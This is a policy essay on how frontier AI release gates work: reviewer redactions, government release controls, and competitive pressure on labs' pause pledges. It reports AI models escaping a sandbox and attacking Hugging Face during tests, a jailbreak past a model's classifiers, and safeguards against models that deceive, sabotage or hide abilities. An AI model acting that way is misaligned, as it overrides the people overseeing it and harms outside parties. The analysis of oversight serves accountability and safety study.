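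There is a good case for redaction. A full account of a company's monitoring would help the people it is meant to catch. Details of computing power and training methods are valuable to competitors, and if they speed up everyone's progress, the industry has less time to build safeguards. Redaction also lets reviewers see more, because a company would show them much less if it had to publish everything they saw. Under the February policy, Anthropic's regular staff still receive the unredacted Risk Report. They can report concerns anonymously and cannot be bound by agreements that stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

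The case against such cuts is that safety and commercial reasons can justify the same one, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided it. Keeping research methods from rivals, for example, protects Anthropic's lead as well as the world's time to prepare. Cuts can also mislead readers. The public report left out the examples behind METR's doubts about monitoring, which gave readers too favourable an impression.

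METR also said that much of the redacted evidence in November had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Review by many people is most useful for evidence like that. People can't repeat an analysis of data they aren't allowed to see, and Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

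Redaction on this scale can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of how AI agents might go rogue inside the companies that develop them, drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR was able to state that, except where noted in the report, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers both the full and redacted drafts of that earlier report so that they could compare them.

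Two further rules would do a company little harm. The reviewer could always state whether the missing evidence makes the risk look higher or lower, which gives rivals nothing useful. Redactions that protect a technical lead could expire after about a year, when the field will have moved on. Readers could then check old reviews against the evidence and decide how far to trust new ones.

### Whether METR is independent enough

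All this assumes that the reviewers are willing to say unwelcome things. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

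Anthropic's February rules exclude reviewers with family members, partners or housemates at the company, but not those with friends there. The field is so small that excluding people with friends there too might rule out most of those who can do the work. METR's conduct is also some evidence of its independence. It criticised the August report in October, when Anthropic could still have vetoed the review, and again in November.

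The objection about size is harder to answer. In its search for incidents, Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer inspection. Six evaluators each reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 13 years of working days to read them all. Anthropic used Claude for that step, and any outside team would also have to rely on AI to choose what to read. If the team uses the developer's own model, part of its evidence comes from the system under review. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Involving more groups would spread the work and make it less dependent on one group's personal relationships.

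Gyges is right about authority. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. METR can publish its opinion that a safeguard falls short, but it can't stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

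## When governments decide whether a model may be released

Governments, unlike METR, can stop a release. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch. Two weeks later it had OpenAI limit a new model to customers whose names officials had seen. No US statute requires a licence to release an AI model, so both companies had to find out what the government wanted as they went along.

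### Three forms of legal gate

An *own-framework duty* requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company still chooses the safeguard and the bar, and the state can act only if the company breaks its own framework or misrepresents what it has done. An *outside bar* is a standard set by someone else, such as a ban on releasing any model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The company decides whether its model passes, but a regulator or court can later find that it was wrong. Under a *permit*, the company may not release the model until an official agrees, so the government becomes the D in the one-line rule.

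California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow their own plans for preventing catastrophes, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the rule covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or do catastrophic harm. The rule also excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. In August, in the last days of the legislative session, it asked California to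 extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated the ban's removal, and the final law is close to California's SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In 2024, California's governor had already vetoed a bill that would have required safety tests before some releases, arguing that it could give the public "a false sense of security".

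The European Union's AI Act has required developers to have a policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework since August 2025, as Nolan (2026) notes in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed and Meta has refused to sign. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk and must find that a model meets them before putting it on the market. They report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can object that the criteria are too lax. In August 2026, under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers and to seek the restriction or recall of a model.

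The US executive order of 2 June 2026 fits none of the three forms. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design classified tests of cyber ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to designate a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", which comes earlier than the public release that press reports generally describe. The order sets a secret trigger but does not name a safeguard or a bar, and it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

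| Rule | Legal form | Who sets the bar | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Own-framework duty | The company | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Own-framework duty | The company | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Own-framework duty with some of an outside bar | The company, subject to the regulator's objections | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers from August 2026 |
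| US, Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary review | Nobody | Signed on 2 June 2026, with the review process still unfinished late that month |
| US, directive to Anthropic | In effect a permit | The Commerce Department, unpublished | Issued on 12 June 2026, lifted on 30 June |

### What a company's own words can bind it to

A dispute over SB 53 arose within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, breaking both its own promise and California law.

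OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, though it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safety report published with the model had clarified it.

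Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before releasing the model. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling on the complaint is public.

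The Hugging Face attack in July weakened OpenAI's position for later models, because the models involved reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. He and other experts told Nolan that the models seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards. But Johnston conceded that this too was disputable, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and outsiders did not know whether the flaws used in the attack qualified.

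OpenAI's reading of its framework may be correct. But when the law requires a company to follow its own framework, every ambiguity in the framework becomes an ambiguity in the legal duty, and the company gets to propose the first interpretation. A court could read unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with standard contracts, but no court has yet had a case in which to do so.

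The duty is much easier to enforce when a company makes precise promises. If xAI promised that a model would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, then released one that answered one in ten, it would clearly be in breach. It is hard to imagine an equally clear case about whether OpenAI had "sufficiently" minimised a risk. The law therefore puts the most pressure on companies that make precise promises, which gives every company a reason to write vague ones. Johnston called the floor set by SB 53 very low, since a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary. But the law can still be enforced against a company that skips a test it promised to run or lies about the result, and its protection for whistleblowers makes it more likely that someone will report this.

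California used more general law to respond to the Hugging Face attack. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and was therefore a "public nuisance". Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also accuses the company of making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. If Bonta wins, the court will in effect have set an external safety bar, but only for OpenAI and only after the attack.

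### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

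The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely legal basis. That law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, but it had never before used one against every foreigner in the world.

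The government had learned of the Amazon researchers' report, in which a jailbroken Fable 5 identified several software flaws and demonstrated how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. All eight models it tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's own small model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor because it let through only probably harmless requests, which the classifiers block as a safety margin.

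Anthropic obviously wanted this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. Alex Stamos, an outsider and former security chief at Facebook, agreed after reviewing an analysis of the research. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action.

On 26 June the government let a limited set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in their talks and the company's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, which is understandable because a few known American organisations are easier to trust than hundreds of millions of users. It is less clear why those organisations had to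 lose Mythos 5, since the Amazon technique got round Fable 5's safeguards and the Mythos partners were already working with fewer of them.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but produced more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic says this assessment covered both the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when the government shut the model down.

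### A gate that closed without a stated bar

Anthropic judged that Fable 5 had passed its bar on 9 June, but an outsider's finding then closed the gate again. Being able to close a gate after release is useful because safeguards can fail later, but most companies' policies give far more detail on when to open a gate than on when to close it.

The weakness was that nobody had announced beforehand what kind of finding would close the gate or reopen it. Outsiders still can't tell whether the new classifier, the CAISI tests, or Anthropic's promises of closer cooperation satisfied the government. Those promises included early access for officials to future models and their safeguards, and computing power for government research. If the bar was that nobody should get any help from the model that its safeguards were meant to block, every company would fail it. Anthropic said that such a standard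 would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The jailbreak scale that Anthropic and its partners began drafting is an attempt to supply the missing standard. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | A high score means | The Amazon finding, on Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help well beyond what existing tools offer, enough to speed up even experts | Very low, since weaker models could do the same |
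| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works within a try or two, with little skill | Not stated |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known | Not stated |

Based on the published facts, the finding would probably have scored low overall, so a government using the scale would have had little reason to suspend the model over it. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

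The draft measures capability gain against the tools widely available at the time, including other AI models. This is the right comparison for deciding whether a jailbreak makes the world more dangerous today. But as every company's models improve, the same jailbreak scores lower each year, even if the help it gives would have caused alarm two years earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem in their capability thresholds by using fixed baselines. A severity scale could report two figures, one measured against current tools and one against the tools of a fixed year.

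### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time. The company had shown the government its plans beforehand, and officials had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, according to its post *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that about 20 customers got access at first.

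Accounts differ on how much power the government had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI says in Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that it supplied names and the government gave feedback. A company that wants permission for a wider launch is unlikely to ignore such feedback, so the difference between feedback and approval may not have mattered much.

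OpenAI's own framework would have allowed the release. OpenAI had judged Sol to be below Critical in cybersecurity because, in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. CAISI ran its own evaluation, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The White House then cleared the model, and OpenAI made it generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

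OpenAI agreed to the request but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called its agreement a short-term step while the administration worked out a repeatable procedure under the executive order.

The order provides for developers and officials to choose early partners together, so Quartz (2026) is only partly right to describe the government-curated list as going beyond it. In practice, however, general release also had to wait until the government was satisfied, which the order doesn't provide for.

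The review also had a gap, because a permit for public release does not cover internal tests. In the month it was released, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests.

### The case for stepping in

Governments have reasons to intervene that companies lack. They know things about hostile states that they can't share, and they are responsible for the people an attack would hurt, who may not be the AI company's customers. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that US officials were worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could use such models to exploit software flaws. Anthropic had warned Washington in April about what Mythos could do. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed the company for alarming everyone with talk of a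 "cyber weapon", but agreed there was some truth in it. An official who believed the warning would find it hard to let the company decide when the danger had passed.

Speed matters too. A government that hears on a Friday of a hole in the safeguards of a widely used model doesn't yet know how serious it is. Roughly, suspending the model is worthwhile if:

*chance that the hole is serious × share of the harm that suspension prevents × harm > cost of suspension*

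Suppose, using invented figures, that a serious hole would cause $10 billion of damage, that suspending the model would prevent all of it, and that keeping the model offline costs $300 million. Suspension then makes sense if the chance that the hole is serious is above 3 percent. Fable 5 had launched three days earlier, and the UK's AI Security Institute had needed only a few hours to get some harmful answers out of it, so an official could reasonably have put the chance above 3 percent.

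The same calculation explains why the case for suspension weakened as the days passed. Suspension prevents much less harm if attackers can get the same help from other models. If it prevents only a tenth of the harm, the chance has to exceed 30 percent to justify it. Once someone had shown that eight other models could reproduce the worst result in the Amazon report, that result no longer justified keeping Fable 5 offline. The best argument for the directive therefore supports a suspension of a few days while experts check the evidence, but not one of 19 days, unless the government had other evidence that it has not disclosed.

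### Improvised rules, favouritism and delay

Most critics of the June decisions objected more to the procedure than to the idea of control. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the US had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from laws meant for other purposes. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic believes that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

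Secret criteria also make favouritism impossible to rule out. The government gave Anthropic an order but made only a request of OpenAI. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. An innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was already in use when the report arrived, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched its model and could wait. But a company that loses under an unpublished rule cannot show that a rival got better treatment, and it has no clear route of appeal. Companies may also hesitate to criticise officials who will soon review their next model.

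The delay partly hurt the people the controls were meant to protect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration in the cybersecurity and technology sectors within days. The first US defenders to regain access had been without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad. Two weeks is about 4 to 8 percent of the six to 12 months' lead that Anthropic expected defenders to have. Losing that much once is tolerable. The uncertainty may do more damage, because a hospital or power company will be reluctant to build its defences around a tool that can suddenly become unavailable.

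A statute could deal with most of these complaints and still let the government act quickly. It could allow an immediate suspension of, say, five days, and require officials to give the company the technical evidence at once. To extend the suspension, they would have to show that the jailbreak exceeded a published level of severity. The law could also set the test for lifting the suspension, let the company appeal, and exempt vetted defenders from the suspension unless the finding concerned them. Officials could still keep intelligence sources secret, since a judge can examine classified evidence in private.

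The administration has instead chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and strong internal controls. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

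Independent audits could address the lack of outside checks before a release, if they come early enough and the auditors can publish their findings. But the accord is not legally binding, and the Commerce Department can still send another private letter. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said after signing that the companies would still have to make the commitments more specific, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

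## Whether a lab can keep its gates when competitors do not

Until a law or an enforceable agreement binds every developer, a lab that holds back a model risks a rival releasing a similar one. Suppose labs A and B each have a new model whose safeguards fall short of the bar, and each can wait or release now. The payoffs in this table are invented. They combine a lab's revenue, influence and share of any damage, and a higher number is better for the lab.

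| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both labs do better if both wait (3 points each) than if both release (1 point each). But each lab gains a point by releasing, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both labs release unless they have some arrangement between them.

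If A promises to wait whatever B does, B releases and A gets nothing. A does better by promising to copy B's choice. If that promise is credible and A can see what B chooses, B gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both release, so B waits.

Labs can promise to keep their gates as long as their competitors do, but this depends on each lab being able to see what the others do. Suppose two labs face this choice with every new model, and each waits until it learns that the other has released early, after which both always release early. If cheating gains a lab one point on the current model and loses it two on every later one, it is worthwhile only if the lab gives each model less than a third of the weight of the one before. If the other lab notices one model later, the cheater gains a point on two models before losing anything, and cheating is worthwhile at any weight below about 58 percent (the square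 root of a third). A lab that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead, perhaps by automating AI research, will give later models little weight, so conditional promises are weakest for the most important models.

A fine of more than one payoff point for releasing below the bar makes waiting the better choice, whatever the other lab does. If inspectors catch only half of the early releases, the fine has to be more than two points.

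### How Anthropic's pause pledge ended

Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to an unconditional promise to wait. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, quotes the company's commitment to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". According to Williams and Freund, the only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

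Even so, in May 2025 Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, and its employees presented the pledge as firm. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from backing out later, even if it wanted to.

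Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It kept all its existing protections, but it now only recommends security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model, which it previously required for more capable models.

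Anthropic's main reason was the problem in the payoff table. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic had other reasons too. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous for that. The political climate had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Some safeguards that future models might need were also beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Williams and Freund report a further argument that the pledge gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold, because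 admitting it could trigger a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who had set out the general form of if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite. Anthropic replaced the pledge with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. Missing a goal would be embarrassing but would not stop a release. By April Anthropic had met two of the goals, including one to launch research projects on unusually strong security.

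If Anthropic justifies going ahead in major part by arguing that its rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. When the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to get governments to act.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In Appendix A of its policy, Anthropic kept three promises about competitors. A "highly capable" model in that appendix is, roughly, one that meets the company's threshold for automating AI research.

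| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
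| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic promises to wait if it is far ahead or if everyone else is being careful. It makes no such promise for a close race against at least one careless rival, when waiting would put it at the greatest disadvantage. Because Anthropic declared in November that it had met its research threshold, both promises could now apply. But OpenAI releases models of similar strength every month or two, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that it is far ahead. It is also unlikely to have strong evidence about every competitor's safety arguments, many of which are private.

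If Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the old exception and the new promises would often lead to the same decision. But as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. When it doesn't know what rivals are doing, which is most of the time, the new policy favours going ahead, whereas the old one favoured waiting.

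In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause in other circumstances. According to the current text, Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This is reassuring about its intentions but adds no obligation, since a company is always free to pause. In July, version 3.4 slightly weakened an internal check by requiring fully unredacted Risk Reports to go to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, who get a minimally redacted version.

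Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has said that OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must publicly acknowledge any change it makes. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other company's.

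OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's old exception, which set no minimum and also applied when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. It also differs from version 3.0, because OpenAI still generally requires sufficient safeguards before release, and the clause is an exception to that rule. But the weaker the least careful rival's safeguards are, the lower the minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of attacks and a rival's stopped 50 percent, OpenAI could drop to 51 percent and still meet that condition. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as the rival's model becomes more dangerous, because attackers could use that model instead.

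Rivals also influence OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because the baseline risk from other companies' models is one factor its Safety Advisory Group considers when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to announce an adjustment only when it uses the formal clause, so competition could lower the bar in this way without outsiders noticing.

### The argument against pausing alone

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended version 3.0 by saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". This conclusion depends on several claims, which critics dispute to different degrees.

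*The total risk from all developers matters most.* Few critics deny this, but Mowshowitz points out that it doesn't justify being the first to build a dangerous model. The old exception applied when a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, so Anthropic would add only a little risk. Version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross first, and he thought it was arguably already in the lead. Going first is the hardest case to defend on the basis of total risk.

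Some rivals would probably carry on if Anthropic stopped, but Mowshowitz argues that a company that treats cooperation as impossible makes others less willing to make sacrifices. Williams and Freund think an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action, whereas a Risk Report with the same conclusion would not. Nobody has tested this. The nearest evidence is the response to a September essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but approving of an essay requires no sacrifice from them.

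*A company that pauses loses its influence on safety.* The journalist Garrison Lovely replies that a company that has decided the race is better with it taking part can never decide not to race. This objection is serious because the claim would justify continuing at any level of danger. How much influence a company loses also depends on how long it pauses. A company that stopped for two years might well become irrelevant, but one that stopped for two months would keep its researchers, its customers and most of its influence.

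Kaplan claims that going ahead adds no risk if others are going ahead anyway. Mowshowitz answers that "reality does not grade on a curve". The claim is more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker who can get the same help from a rival's model gains little from Anthropic's. But if each company's models might escape control independently, every additional company adds risk. Suppose five labs each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent. If one lab stops and the other four carry on, it falls to 7.8 percent.

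The claim that governments were not going to make everyone wait was a fair description of Washington in February 2026. Williams and Freund reply that if regulation is the only solution, Anthropic should have pushed harder for it. Amodei has since pushed harder for regulation.

The criticism reached a wider public in November. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes a statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the end of the pause pledge. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead.

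Mowshowitz says the complaint against Anthropic is that it benefited from its promise to pause, for example in recruiting people worried about safety, and then broke it. He says almost nobody thinks the company should pause purely because it once promised to. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, concedes that he and many colleagues had made the commitments sound more binding than they were. Williams and Freund eventually decided that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep.

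Although there is a strong argument against a lab pausing indefinitely on its own, it applies only weakly to a short pause. Anthropic could have promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would delay any model by up to, say, three months if the safeguards were not ready. Outsiders could have held it to that specific promise, and keeping it would not have risked Anthropic's place in the industry.

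### How gates give way

A company can get past its own gate without openly breaking a rule, by changing part of the rule.

| What the company does | Documented case |
|---|---|
| Redefines the trigger | In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher with a much higher one |
| Lowers the bar | In May 2025 Anthropic reduced the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security had to stop |
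| Narrows what the policy covers | In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed references to cyber operations |
| Uses an exception | No known use of a competitor clause |
| Rewrites the policy | In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause pledge |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The security standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change extended that exemption to all insiders working for a state and to sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Anthropic explained that the biological threat required many people to have unguarded access to the model, which was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from theft. That is plausible, but lowering a standard about a week before having to meet it invites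 suspicion. Outsiders can't tell whether the old standard would have delayed the model.

The change of trigger had similar timing. Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that it was getting harder to rule out. This also removed the duty to show that the risks were acceptable once a model crossed that threshold. Thomas says staff had been able to read similar drafts for at least three months, so Anthropic can't have invented the change in those two weeks. Anthropic had also promised sabotage reports on stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold. And redefining a trigger doesn't always let a company escape it. Anthropic revised the new threshold in April and July, then declared in November that it had met that threshold.

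What a lab's policy covers can also differ from what the lab does. Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy six weeks before it announced that it was holding back Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Cyber operations had only been under assessment and were never a formal threshold, and Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer have expected them to cause a catastrophe. In this case the company was stricter than its written policy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and said it would address persuasion through other policies. That may be sensible, but no finding about persuasion can now trigger a gate under the framework.

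Competitor clauses seem to have gone unused. The closest thing to an exception in practice is OpenAI's disputed reading of its framework, which exempted GPT-5.3-Codex from some of the safeguards listed for High ability. A company that can rewrite its policy has little need to invoke a clause that would require it to admit publicly that it was lowering its safeguards.

Rewriting the whole policy is at least visible. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, since quietly changing the policy just before a release would have been worse. A notice period would help with smaller changes. If companies published any loosening of their rules 90 days before it took effect, they could not easily tailor them to a model about to launch.

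### What it cost to hold back

The same companies have also held back to their own disadvantage. Anthropic kept Mythos-level ability off general sale for two months, and OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

In the latest example, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei revealed the company's training delay on 30 November. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

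Some of these decisions sacrificed less than they seem to have. In April Anthropic's models were ahead in hacking ability, so a rival was unlikely to immediately sell the public an equally capable one. Anthropic also won publicity and goodwill from some of the world's largest companies. OpenAI's first pause followed an attack by its own models on another company, and a second attack would have been very damaging. After cancelling GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 seven weeks later and kept its place in the market.

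Anthropic's training delay is better evidence, because the company had a close rival and had just sold shares to the public. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, a six-week delay may now hold back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have at the earlier pace. But the delay affects only one stage of one model's development, and Anthropic can continue its other work.

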